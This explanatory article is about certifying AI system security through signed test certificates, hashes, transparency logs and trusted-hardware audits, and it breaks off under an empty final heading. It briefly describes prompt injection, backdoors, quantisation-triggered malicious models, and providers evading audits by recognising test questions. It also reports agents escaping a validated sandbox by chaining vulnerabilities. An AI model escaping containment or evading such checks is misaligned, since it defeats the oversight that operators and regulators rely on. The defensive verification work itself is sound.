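# Certifying the security of AI systems with publicly verifiable test certificates

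## What a security certificate for an AI system says

A security certificate for an AI system is a signed statement that a named system met stated security criteria. Usually, a laboratory or consultancy first attacks the system and records the results. Someone then signs a short document that the developer can show to customers, insurers or regulators, few of whom could inspect the system themselves. A stricter kind of certificate is publicly verifiable, so anyone can check it from published material without asking the issuer or the developer. Most of the disagreement about such certificates is over whether a certified system is secure or has only passed particular tests, which even public verification doesn't settle.

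The specimen below is invented, as are the product, the test suite and the laboratory in it.

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| System | Parcel Helper 3.2, a customer-service agent |
| Hash of the system (SHA-256) | 7c1e90b4 … 03aad25f |
| Test suite | Customer Agent Attack Suite, version 2.4 |
| Attacks tried | 3,000 |
| Result | Pass: no attack made the agent disclose another customer's address |
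| Date of test | 14 September 2026 |
| Expiry date | 13 March 2027 |
| Issuer | Tarnbrook Laboratory, with its digital signature |

### The specimen field by field

The product is an agent, a language model that can act through other software. This one looks up orders in a parcel company's database. Its name, "Parcel Helper 3.2", identifies very little, because the company can give that name to any software.

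The hash identifies which files the certificate covers. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and a small change to the file gives an unrelated one. For example, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches a given hash, so anyone who has the agent's files can check them against the certificate by computing the hash. However, most customers of a commercial AI product never have those files, and the hash covers only what the developer put into them.

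A test suite is a collection of attacks with rules for scoring the outcome. Bureau Veritas' *Pentesting of AI* describes how one company's testers first work out which threats matter for the application, then send it prompts from a database of thousands. The company has sorted these prompts, some of which come from public benchmarks, by the Open Web Application Security Project's list of ten leading risks for language-model applications. The certificate should give the suite's version number because a test doesn't cover attacks added to the suite afterwards. The count of 3,000 is only a rough measure of coverage, since 3,000 rewordings of one trick cover less than 300 different tricks would.

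The result depends on what the issuer counted as a failure. In the specimen, the issuer counted only disclosure of another customer's address. An agent that disclosed no addresses but paid out an unauthorised refund in all 3,000 attacks would still have passed.

The 180 days between test and expiry match the validity period in *Overview*, a help page from Astra, which sells certificates after penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into a system). Astra will extend a certificate by another 180 days after a lighter scan if the customer has made only minor updates, but tells customers to order a new test after a major release. An expiry date is the issuer's guess at how long a result stays useful, and it stays the same even if the company changes its agent the day after the test.

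The certificate ends with a digital signature. The laboratory has two numbers called keys, and it keeps one private and publishes the other. A signing program computes a hash of the certificate's text and combines it with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone can then run the text, the signature and the public key through a checking program, which accepts them only if the holder of the private key signed exactly that text. If someone changes 3,000 to 30,000, the check fails. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) lists forgery among the weaknesses of AI certificates. A signature is the standard remedy, but it works only if the reader gets the public key from a source the forger does not control. The signature is not evidence about the test, because a laboratory that ran no attacks could produce an equally valid one.

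Real documents can contain less than the specimen. *Letter of Attestation* (Chell, 2025) reports on a test that the consultancy MDSec ran on a web platform of the software company Sophos between 11 November 2024 and 7 January 2025. The testers found no critical or high-severity problems, but they found three medium, two low and five informational ones. The letter has no hash, version number, count of attacks or expiry date. Chell limits it to "a specific point in time" and declines to endorse the product against future events. Salesforce's *Vulnerability/Penetration Report Summary* for an AI sales product describes the tests and their scope but deliberately omits the findings.

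### Issuers, audits and unsettled words

The issuer of a certificate is the body that signs it, which may not be the body that ran the test and may even be the developer. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), quotes a stricter definition of certification, under which an independent body must state that the system met criteria fixed in advance. Oracle's *Security Certificate Declaration* would not qualify, because Oracle issued it for its own product. It lists security tests of the product with their completion dates, and reports that Oracle dealt with all the critical findings from an analysis of the source code. The declaration may be accurate, but it gives readers no independent confirmation.

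An audit differs from a test. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) defines auditing as a structured assessment of whether an organisation's present or past behaviour fits relevant principles, regulations or norms. An auditor might read the parcel company's security policy and confirm that staff follow it, without ever sending the agent a hostile message. In *How a Penetration Test Builds Customer Trust & Strengthens ISO 42001 Certification*, Tomkiel (2026) warns that certification to ISO 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI, is not always enough on its own. The audit firm Schellman first published his article, which recommends penetration tests, so the advice may reflect a commercial interest, but the distinction between audits and tests still holds.

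A post-test certificate here means a signed statement, issued after testing, that a named AI system passed named security tests. The term has no settled definition. The nearest trade term is "letter of attestation", which Packetlabs' *Penetration Testing Letters of Attestation* (2026) describes as a formal document in which a security firm confirms that a test took place and outlines its scope. In computer hardware, "attestation" means a statement signed by a chip about which code and data it ran, and the word has only that meaning below. Cryptographers use "certificate" in another sense. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) uses it for a checkable proof that an agent's action satisfies a formal policy, which requires no test.

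"Publicly verifiable" has a loose sense and a strict one. Astra applies the phrase to its certificates because a recipient can look up a certificate's ID on Astra's own website. That lookup confirms only that Astra's database holds an entry, and the reader still depends on Astra for everything else. The customer's dashboard also has controls for editing a certificate's details or deleting it. The cryptographic sense is stricter. In *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (2026), whoever trains a model publishes it with a certificate, and any later user can check for themselves that the model is statistically valid on data of their own choosing. The strict sense matters for this subject, but even it rarely removes all need for trust, so anyone who calls a certificate publicly verifiable should also state what the reader still has to trust.

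### Secure against whom

A claim that a system is secure makes sense only relative to a threat model, which describes what needs protection, who attacks it, and what that attacker can see and do. For Parcel Helper, the threat model might cover customers' addresses and an attacker from the public who types into the chat window and sees only the replies. The threat model changes if the same attacker can hide text in a delivery note that the agent later reads, or if the attacker is an employee with a password to the server. The agent may withstand attacks under one of these threat models and fail immediately under another.

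Attacks on AI systems fall into a few broad types. In a jailbreak, a user writes an input that makes a model produce something its developer trained or configured it to refuse. Prompt injection hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page, and makes the model act against its own user or operator. Data poisoning plants examples in the training data that distort what the model learns. Some attackers do this to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. An attacker who steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run a copy without the operator's restrictions. *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit* (2026), from the security firm NVISO, adds model extraction, in which an attacker reconstructs a model from its answers, and supply-chain attacks.

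If version 2.4 of the specimen's suite consists of typed messages, the pass provides no evidence of security against backdoors or weight theft, and may provide little evidence of security against prompt injection.

### The test claim and the security claim

Two quite different statements can stand behind the word "pass" in the specimen. The test claim is this:

> On 14 September 2026, the system with this hash, in the configuration tested, did not disclose another customer's address in any of 3,000 attacks from version 2.4 of the suite.

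And the security claim:

> No member of the public who can only type into the chat window can make this system disclose another customer's address.

The test claim describes 3,000 past events, so an outsider with good enough records could check it completely. The security claim covers every message that anyone could type, in any order, and nobody can try them all. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) points out that one recovered secret disproves a claim that a system never leaks, while a search that recovers nothing doesn't show whether untested prompts would leak one. If a customer extracts an address in October, the security claim is false, but the test claim is still true and the laboratory's certificate is still accurate.

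Kang and Kim (2026) state in logical terms, in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, that a passed test covers only the input tested and that no finite number of passed tests proves a claim about every input. Their example is an isolated environment that OpenAI had tested and validated. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from it by chaining together previously unknown vulnerabilities.

Tests can still be evidence for a security claim. Brundage and colleagues use "verifiable" more loosely than mathematicians do. They call a claim verifiable if it is falsifiable and if evidence and arguments can bear on how likely it is to be true. The security claim about Parcel Helper meets that standard. Brundage and colleagues also describe a format from the nuclear, aviation and defence industries that separates a claim, the evidence for it, and the argument that connects the two. In those terms, the specimen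 contains evidence, from which the reader has to infer a claim. It contains no argument for why 3,000 failed attacks should make the next one likely to fail.

### What a reader has to settle

Anyone who wants to rely on the specimen has five questions to answer.

1. Who signed it? The signature identifies a key, and the reader has to find out whether the key belongs to an independent laboratory or to the developer. Buckley, Byrne and colleagues, in *Towards AI Transparency and Accountability*, propose public registers of AI systems with certificates attached, and even they would let regulators accept a developer's own assessment.

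2. Did the test run as stated? An outsider could repeat it if the laboratory published the suite and the developer gave access to the system. But a developer who has the suite can train the agent to pass it. Buckley and colleagues therefore recommend that developers know the goals and structure of an assessment and never see its content, which also keeps that content from any member of the public who wants to check. Hardware attestation and zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation gave a stated result without revealing its secret inputs, are two attempts to escape this bind.

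3. Is this the system in use? A user of the chat window sees replies and has no direct view of the files that produced them. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) states what the user would need: assurance that the reply really is the output of the named program on the user's own input. The problem is older than AI. Under Common Criteria, the main international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, a certificate covers one version in one configuration and does not extend to the next release, as Patel (2026), in *SoK*, explains.

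4. What follows for inputs that nobody tested? Statistics can help if the tested inputs are a fair sample of what the system will meet. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) offers a guarantee of this sort for filters in which a language model decides whether a message is malicious. The guarantee holds only while the mix of attacks stays as it was in the sample, and a shift in that mix can invalidate the certificate.

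5. What about attackers who adapt? A real attacker studies the agent's replies, changes the message and tries again, and has no reason to resemble anyone's sample. The same paper excludes such attackers from its guarantee outright.

### The proposals of 2020 and 2021

Three early papers addressed parts of this problem, though none aimed to design a security certificate. Brundage and colleagues objected that AI companies were publishing ethics principles that outsiders could not check. They wrote that claims about AI development were often too vague to assess with the little information available to the public. Their ten recommendations include third-party auditing, exercises in which a "red team" plays the attacker, and secure hardware for machine learning, but not a certificate. They conceded that auditors did not yet have established techniques for AI systems and that some important claims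 cannot be verified at all.

In *SECure*, Gupta, Lanteigne and Kingsley (2020) proposed a certificate for the social and environmental effects of AI systems, modelled on the LEED label for buildings. One of their criticisms of existing certificates also applies to security: companies display the certification mark widely, but the Statement of Applicability, which records which parts of the system the assessor examined, is hard to obtain. Gupta and colleagues would include that statement in the certificate. They would also have the certificate expire after a very short time, because a system that keeps learning soon differs from the one the assessor examined. Frequent recertification costs money, so they want to automate as much of the process as possible. Automation creates a problem for security tests, because a fixed suite that runs every few weeks is the easiest kind for a developer to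 prepare for.

In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) imagined bodies that certify AI systems as truthful, and asked how a user could tell whether a developer had deployed the same system it showed the certifier. They knew of no general solution unless the user trusts some part of the remote hardware or software. As a fallback, they proposed occasional audits, with severe penalties for developers who deploy the wrong system. Software could also check for the user that a particular company deployed the system, that the company claims the system is certified, that a well-known body has certified one of the company's AI systems, and that no one has ever revoked any of the company's certifications. They call the result a strong indication but not an absolute guarantee. All four checks concern the company and its record, so a company that replaced its certified model with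 a cheaper one would still pass them until an auditor noticed.

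## Which system a certificate covers, and for how long

The specimen certificate for Parcel Helper 3.2 gives one hash for "the system" but does not list the files that were hashed. If the developer hashed only the model's weights, the certificate does not cover most of what determines whether a customer's address leaks.

### The parts of a deployed agent

An agent such as Parcel Helper has at least these parts besides its weights:

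- The system prompt is text that the company places ahead of every conversation, for example an order never to reveal another customer's details.
- Filters are separate programs that block suspicious messages on their way into or out of the model.
- Tools are functions the model can call, such as an order lookup.
- Permissions limit what each tool can do.
- Retrieval data are documents that the software fetches and adds to the conversation, such as help pages.
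- Memory consists of notes kept from earlier conversations.
- The serving software runs the model. Its settings include the numerical precision of the weights and the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is.

The permissions may matter more than the weights for the specimen's security claim. If the lookup tool returns only the orders of the customer who is logged in, no typed message can make it return another customer's address, whatever the model does. If it returns anyone's orders, only the model and the filters can prevent such a leak. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) argues that an agent's capability lies as much in the software around the model as in the model itself. He adds that the firm that trains a model is often not the one that deploys it, so a company may want a certificate for an agent whose weights it has never had.

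A laboratory that tests the model alone, with no tools connected, can truthfully report a pass without testing the risky part. Patel, who used to evaluate products under Common Criteria, says some vendors of conventional products draw the boundary so narrowly that it excludes the parts customers rely on. Others include those parts but assign their security functions to the surrounding environment, for instance by declaring that the customer's own directory handles logins. The function then becomes an assumption, which nobody tests. A certificate for Parcel Helper could do the same by adding the clause "assuming that the lookup tool returns only the current customer's orders". Boundaries can also be too wide. Patel describes evaluations that stalled because the vendor had included components it did not control and could not produce evidence about them. A company that builds its agent on a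 rented model would be in that position from the start.

### Four changes to a certified agent

The usual way to make a vague scope precise is to use a manifest, which lists every component with its hash or version number. Hashing the manifest gives a single fingerprint for the whole system, because changing any listed file changes that file's hash and therefore the manifest's hash.

Suppose the laboratory recorded a hash of the weights and a hash of a full manifest on 14 September. In October the company quantises the weights, storing each number at lower precision to save memory. It also adds a sentence to the system prompt asking the agent to be more helpful, adds a tool that reads delivery notes, and patches a filter to stop a newly reported attack.

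| Change | Hash of the weights | Hash of the manifest | Do the September results still hold? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quantising the weights | Changes if the company stores a new file; stays the same if the serving software converts the old file as it loads | Changes, provided the manifest includes the serving settings | Perhaps for most attacks, but only a retest can tell |
| Editing the system prompt | Stays the same | Changes | Unknown |
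| Adding a tool | Stays the same | Changes | They never covered attacks through the new tool, and the rest need a retest |
| Patching a filter | Stays the same | Changes | Largely, if the new filter blocks everything the old one blocked; otherwise unknown |

Quantisation has little effect on some ordinary benchmark scores but lowers others. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared models with copies quantised to 8 bits. The larger Llama 3 model scored 78.17% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and its quantised copy scored 77.84%. The smaller Llama 3 model fell from 20.43% to 15.24% on a set of mathematics problems. Neither benchmark measures security. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker can prepare a model that appears benign at full precision but becomes harmful when quantised. A laboratory that tested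 only the full-precision file would certify such a model.

Small edits to a system prompt can have measurable effects too. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, asked models to make trivial choices, such as picking a number, and then changed the configuration around them. They classed some changes as minor, including neutral system prompts and small shifts in temperature. Some of these minor changes altered the answers of three of four models enough that a statistical test often flagged the model as different, even though the model itself was unchanged. Picking numbers has nothing to do with leaking addresses, so the result doesn't show that the edited agent is less secure, but it does mean that a one-sentence edit can't be dismissed as too small to matter.

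The delivery-note tool opens a route for prompt injection, which the 3,000 typed messages did not test.

The filter is the one case where some of the old results can carry over without retesting. Suppose the patched filter blocks every message the old one blocked, plus some more, and nothing else in the agent changes. Each single-message attack from September then either reaches the same agent as before or is refused, so the patch gives it no new way to obtain an address. Long conversations are harder to reason about, because a refusal changes what follows. If the company instead retrained the filter on new examples, the new version may let through messages that the old one blocked.

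Even a full manifest has gaps. Retrieval data and memory can change by the hour, so a manifest can usefully record where they come from but not what they will contain. Another company can change a remote tool without changing its address. If the model is rented, the manifest may identify it only by name. Correcting a spelling mistake also changes the manifest's hash as much as deleting a filter does. Publishing the manifest along with its hash lets readers see which component changed.

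### Checking the model behind an API

Most outsiders cannot hash the model because they reach it only through an API, an interface that accepts requests and returns text from someone else's computers. The provider may serve a smaller or quantised model to save money, or an older one when its machines are busy, and outsiders can rarely detect this from a single reply.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers. They then tested 24 endpoints (individual models) at three of the services, and 45.83% failed a fingerprint check, which looks for the model's characteristic answers. On medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through the official API and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues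 caution that a fingerprint match is evidence of which model answered, not proof, and they do not extend the result to the other 14 services. The failure rate is also weak evidence about official providers, which have more reputation to lose than anonymous resellers.

The resold models' harmfulness scores were sometimes higher and sometimes lower than the official models' scores, by a factor of up to nearly two. A laboratory that tests an agent through an unverified endpoint could therefore certify the wrong model without knowing it.

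Cai and colleagues asked how well a customer could detect substitution. In their setup the customer has a trusted copy of the advertised model and tests whether the API's replies come from the same probability distribution. They considered a provider who tries to avoid detection by quantising the model, by sending only some requests to the cheaper one, by recognising test questions and answering those honestly, or by restricting what the API reveals. Most methods did badly:

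- Classifiers trained to recognise a model's style had reached about 98% accuracy between different models in earlier work. Between a model and its quantised copy they scored about 50%, no better than a coin toss.
- Asking the model for its name failed when the provider put a false name in the system prompt.
- A statistical comparison of whole replies could detect full quantisation of the larger models. When the provider sent only 20% of requests to the quantised copy, the test raised an alarm about as often as it would for an honest provider.
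- Exact comparison failed even without cheating. With randomness switched off, replies from API services to 100 questions never exactly matched those of the same model run locally, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

The best software method compared the probabilities that the model assigned to each piece of text. It needs the original weights and an API that returns those probabilities, but many providers return few or none. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software method was both usable in every case and robust against a determined provider.

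Newer tests are cheaper and more sensitive. Miao and colleagues use the fact that language models pick some options more often than others when asked to choose at random, and that these preferences differ between models. Their auditor asks the suspect endpoint five such questions, 50 times each, and compares the answers with 1,000 stored answers per question from a trusted endpoint. Each question yields a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the two endpoints answer alike. The auditor converts each p-value p into tan(π(0.5 − p)), averages the five results and converts the average back into one combined p-value. This formula gives great weight to a single very small p-value. If four questions give p = 0.5 and the fifth gives 0.001, the average is about 64 and the combined p-value is 0.005, well below the usual threshold of 0.05.

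One study tested all 240 ways of passing off one of 16 models as another. The average p-value was mostly between 0.001 and 0.0001 for substitutes, and above 0.5 for honest endpoints. An audit of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models with calculated costs. *KBF* (2026), which uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a provider money, and flagged none of 16 honest controls.

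Both results concern wholesale substitution, whereas *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tests for a provider who replaces one reply in ten. It scores how surprising each reply would be coming from the advertised model, adjusts for shifts that affect the whole batch, such as a different temperature, and counts the replies that still stand out. With 200 requests, it had at least a 69% chance of catching 10% substitution in 13 of 16 settings. Two earlier tests never caught it in the settings where the paper compared them. But in one setting, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform. *API-TAIL* never caught this substitution when it affected 10% of replies, and caught it 7% of the time at 25%. This matters for security certificates because an older release may lack later fixes.

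A certificate must also specify which changes make a system different from the one tested. According to *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026), a test that identifies which model is answering mostly accepts a changed temperature, an added system prompt or 8-bit weights. A test based on the exact probabilities of the text rejected every session in which only the temperature had changed. The first test is better for billing disputes but too tolerant for a certificate, since it would often accept two of the changes in the table above. The stricter test would fail honest providers whenever they adjusted a setting the certificate had left open.

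A provider can undermine all these tests by recognising the auditor's questions and sending only those to the certified model. Miao and colleagues leave that problem to future work. They also point out that a difference in behaviour doesn't reveal its cause, which could be a new model, a hidden tool or an edited prompt. Each method also needs a trusted copy for comparison. The official API can serve as one for a famous model, but there is none for Parcel Helper unless the laboratory kept one.

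### SFAIR's repeated tests

*Towards a Secure Framework for Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Elahi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes SFAIR, a scheme in which a regulator tests a system before release and keeps a copy of the version it approved. Afterwards, software on the regulator's machine sends the same randomly chosen inputs to the copy and the deployed system, at random times and under masked file names. This prevents the provider from preparing for the test or replaying old answers. A second program, the monitor, runs in a hardware-isolated area of the provider's machine. It records when the system's files were created and modified, along with the versions of the surrounding software, and alerts the regulator to any unregistered change.

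The trial used a program that detects faces and classifies gender. SFAIR drew 100 inputs from a pool of 500 for each of four properties: accuracy, fairness, speed and robustness to small distortions of the image. Over 500 runs with an unchanged system, the deployed version and the preserved copy both averaged 79.83 out of 100. The researchers then retrained the deployed version with 5% more images, and it averaged 90.06 against 79.72 for the copy. The retrained system had improved and still failed, because SFAIR checks whether a system has stayed the same. (To run this trial they had to switch off a separate identity check, which would have stopped the test earlier.)

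The design addresses the objection that a provider can prepare for a known test, but it has had only this one small trial, and it transfers poorly to language models. The identity check requires the deployed system to reproduce the copy's confidence scores exactly, but the replies Cai and colleagues collected from different services did not match even as text. Elahi and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to keep a faithful copy of a very large system. For systems like ChatGPT, they suggest comparison with stored baseline scores, which they say would be easier to cheat by guessing or replay. The monitor also relies on file times, which a machine's administrator can often reset. A hash would be stronger evidence. The result is also not publicly verifiable, because the regulator sees both sets of scores and everyone else has to trust the regulator.

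Hardware attestation gives outsiders more to check. But existing attestation systems for machine learning record the configuration only at start-up, and an attacker can later replace the weights or redirect requests to another model (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026, *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution*).

### Expiry and revocation

A certificate can lose its value because the company changes the system or because attackers learn a technique that the test suite did not contain. Someone who can compare the manifest with the running system can detect a change to the system, but not a new attack technique. An expiry date is a crude way to limit the harm from both, because it forces a new test whether or not anyone has noticed a problem.

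Web certificates are signed files that let a browser confirm it has reached the real site. In 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where browser makers and certificate issuers agree on rules, voted to cut the maximum lifetime of these certificates in steps from 398 days to 47 days by 2029. Renewing them that often is practical because the process is automatic, and for most web certificates the issuer only has to check that the applicant controls the domain name. A 47-day certificate for Parcel Helper would need about eight rounds of attacks a year. An issuer could afford to run an automated suite that often, but could hardly afford to pay skilled human testers for every round.

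An issuer can revoke a certificate before it expires by signing a notice that it is no longer valid and publishing the notice in a list or through an online service. This works only if readers check for the notice. Browsers that could not reach such a service have commonly accepted the certificate anyway, so an attacker who controlled the victim's connection could block the warning. A customer who saves the Parcel Helper certificate as a PDF in September is even less likely to learn that it was revoked in October.

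The issuer also has to decide whether to revoke a certificate. If a customer gets the certified system to reveal a stranger's address, the issuer has to learn of the failure, reproduce it and then publicly withdraw a certificate that its own client paid for. The certificate should therefore state what triggers revocation, who may report a failure, how quickly the issuer must respond and where readers can check its status.

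### Transparency logs

Issuers can make mistakes or cheat. In 2011, intruders at DigiNotar, a Dutch issuer of web certificates, created valid certificates for sites they did not own, including Google's. Google's engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs in which anyone can look for certificates issued in their name. Major browsers now reject web certificates that lack evidence of submission to such logs.

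A transparency log would suit AI certificates. It is a public record that the operator can add to but cannot change or delete from without outsiders being able to detect it. At present, an issuer can keep its records in an ordinary database and alter them at will.

The log achieves this with a hash tree. If there are eight certificates, A to H, the operator hashes each one, joins the hashes in pairs, and hashes each pair, which leaves four hashes. Two more rounds leave a single hash, the root, which the operator signs and publishes. To prove that C is in the log, the operator supplies only three hashes: those for D, the pair A and B, and the group E to H. The reader hashes C and combines the result with these three in that order, joining and hashing at each step as the operator did. If the final hash equals the published root, C is in the log. As with single files, nobody knows a practical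 way to forge a match.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. Twenty doublings give 1,048,576 entries, so a proof for a log of a million certificates needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. A similar short proof shows that today's tree contains all of yesterday's entries, unchanged and in the same order. Anyone who saved yesterday's root can therefore catch an operator who has changed the earlier part of the log.

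A dishonest operator could still keep two trees and show one root to auditors and another to a chosen victim. To prevent this, readers need to compare the roots they receive or rely on independent witnesses who sign each root they have seen. Proof that a certificate is in the log also doesn't show whether it was later revoked. To check that, a reader must search the later entries or trust someone who does.

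A log entry, like a signature, is not evidence that the laboratory ran the test. Nor does it show that the software answering customers is the system named in the certificate. The log may also omit failures, since a developer could hire three laboratories and log only the one pass. Issuers could partly address this by logging each planned test before it starts, with the manifest's hash and the suite's version, so that anyone could see which tests had no published result.

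### The patch dilemma

On 1 October a researcher reports a message that makes Parcel Helper reveal addresses. The company patches its filter the same afternoon. The patched agent no longer matches the manifest on the certificate, so the company can run either the certified version, which is known to be unsafe, or the repaired version, which has no certificate. If a customer's contract requires a certified system, the company has a reason to delay the repair.

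Any certificate that covers one exact version has this problem. Widening its scope to "version 3.2 and later" would remove the problem, but the certificate would lose most of its meaning. Three other remedies are more serious.

Under the first option, the laboratory retests only what changed. This suits parts with narrow, known connections to the rest of the system, such as a filter that can only block more messages than before. It works poorly for edits to the prompt or the weights, which can alter any reply. Somebody must also decide which changes are minor, and a company that wants to avoid a full test should not make that decision. For automated suites, partial retesting may not save enough to justify arguing over which changes are minor. Once a laboratory has built a suite of 3,000 attacks, running them all again costs little compared with paying people to invent new ones. A laboratory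 could sensibly rerun the whole automated suite after every change and keep the human testers for new tools, new permissions and new models.

The second remedy is to certify the release process. The issuer examines how the company reviews, tests and approves changes, and every release that goes through that process is covered. Repairs can then go out within hours. But the certificate then reports an audit result and no longer shows how a named system performed under attack. The company can restore some of that information by publishing a signed record for each release in a transparency log, with the manifest's hash, the test suite's version and the results. Readers could then see what the company claims for each version, though they would still have to trust the company to run the tests honestly.

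The third is continuous monitoring, which can be cheap. At the highest price that Miao and colleagues calculated, an hourly audit would cost about $420 a year. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes B3IT, a method designed for such monitoring. It searches for inputs on which even a tiny change to a model visibly shifts the output, then keeps sending those inputs and watches for a shift. It cost a thirtieth as much as the next best method with the same limited access. But this monitoring detects only that a model has changed, not whether the change made it safer, so an urgent repair can set off the same alarm as a secret downgrade. SFAIR likewise raises an alert for any modification that the provider has not registered. Someone therefore has to decide which changes are permitted before monitoring can enforce that rule.

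The remedies work better together. An issuer could let a certificate cover security repairs to named components for a fixed period, say 14 days, if the company logs the new manifest on the day of release and the laboratory reruns the full automated suite before the period ends. During that period the certificate would rest partly on trust in the company's process, and the issuer should state this on the certificate. If the rerun fails or never happens, the cover lapses automatically. The company could then repair the agent on 1 October without breaking its contract, and a customer who checked the log on 2 October would see that the version in use was awaiting its retest.

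## Verifying a test with trusted hardware

A transparency log can't show that Tarnbrook Laboratory ran the 3,000 attacks, and outsiders can't repeat them while the developer keeps the agent's weights secret and the laboratory keeps its attacks secret. One way to verify the test without revealing either is to run it in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that isolates a computation from anyone with access to the machine, including the machine's owner, and signs statements about what it ran.

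### How a stranger can check what a TEE ran

Normally, the administrator of a computer can read or change anything in its memory. The processor blocks that access to a trusted execution environment (TEE), even for the operating system and the hypervisor, the program that shares one machine among several customers. It also encrypts the TEE's memory. Intel's SGX, an early TEE, protects single programs. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines (simulated computers with their own operating systems), which makes it easier to fit in a language model and the software around it. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) explains that a TEE separates the company that runs the chip, such as a cloud provider, from the company that secures it, such as Intel.

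When a TEE starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software it loads. This hash is called the measurement. The software can later supply its own data, such as a test score or the hash of a model. The hardware signs the measurement and the data together, using a private key that should never leave the hardware. The signed statement is called an attestation.

Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, lists what the recipient of an attestation has to check:

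- The signature traces back, through a chain of signed keys, to the chip's manufacturer.
- The measurement matches that of software the recipient trusts.
- The attestation contains a random number that the recipient has just sent, so it can't be a replay of an old one.

The measurement is the hardest of these for a stranger to check, because a hash doesn't reveal what a program does. A program that printed "pass" without running any test would still get a valid attestation. Someone therefore has to publish the source code and build instructions, so that anyone can build the software and compare hashes, and someone competent has to read the code.

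The random number suits a live connection better than a published certificate, which people may read months later. For a certificate, the laboratory could instead use a public value that nobody could have predicted, such as the day's lottery numbers. This shows that the attestation was made after the draw, and recording it in a transparency log shows that it was made before the log entry.

### Attestable Audits step by step

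*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure for cases where the developer won't share the model, the auditor will show the tests only to a regulator, and neither trusts the rented machine. The paper calls the procedure an audit, but it is a test in the sense used here. For Parcel Helper's model, it would work as follows.

1. The laboratory and a regulator agree on the test code and the test data.

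2. If the model is too large for the TEE that will run the test, the developer first has it quantised inside another TEE. That TEE hashes the original and the smaller copy, returns the copy in encrypted form, and publishes an attestation that links the two hashes.

3. A fresh TEE starts for the test. It generates a pair of keys and attests to its software and its public key. The developer checks this attestation and encrypts the model with a key that only the TEE can recover. The laboratory does the same with its test code and data. The owner of the machine sees only encrypted files, and neither party can read the other's.

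4. The TEE decrypts everything and runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off area that stops hostile code in the model or the test from tampering with the rest of the TEE's software. Only one overall result comes out.

5. The TEE publishes the result in a transparency log, along with an attestation that ties it to the hashes of the model and the tests, and then shuts down.

6. To serve customers, another TEE downloads the attestations from the log. The developer loads the model, and the TEE stops if the model's hash doesn't match. A customer checks the TEE's attestation, sends an encrypted message and gets back a reply with a fresh attestation, which links the message and the reply to the model and its test result.

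In step 5 of the paper's pseudocode, the TEE signs the hashes of the model and the tests but not the result, although the text says that the attestation covers all three. A real system would have to sign the result too, or someone could publish a false score beside a genuine attestation.

Step 6 deals with the substitution problem, which most of the software methods in the previous section failed to solve. The customer doesn't have to infer from the style of a reply which model wrote it. A customer who receives a bad answer could also use that answer's attestation to show a regulator that the tests missed something.

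| Party | What it keeps secret | Whom it has to trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | The model's weights | The TEE's manufacturer, and whoever checked the TEE's published software |
| Laboratory | The tests, except from the regulator | The same, and the regulator not to leak the tests |
| Regulator | The tests it has seen | The manufacturer and the published software |
| Customer | Messages and replies | The manufacturer and the published software, and the laboratory and regulator to have chosen worthwhile tests |

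The last entry matters most for the certificate. The public sees only a hash of the tests, and a suite of 3,000 weak attacks would produce an equally valid attestation. The laboratory could partly address this by publishing each suite when it retires it. Anyone could then hash the suite and check whether it was used for the old certificates.

Scoring is another weak point, because many suites use a language model to judge the replies. Bicakci discusses a similar case, where a public agency uses a model to help score grant applications. Attestation would show which model and scoring guide the agency used on each application, but not whether the score was good. Applicants could also hide instructions to the scoring model in their documents. In a security test, text in an agent's replies could mislead the judging model in the same way, and the attestation would still be valid.

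Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on Nitro Enclaves, a TEE from Amazon's cloud division. Amazon both secures and runs this hardware, so it lacks the separation between those roles that makes TEEs attractive. The researchers suggest repeating the procedure on several manufacturers' TEEs, so that readers can choose which attestation to believe. But this puts the model and the tests in several places, and one broken TEE is enough to leak them.

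### What the prototype measured

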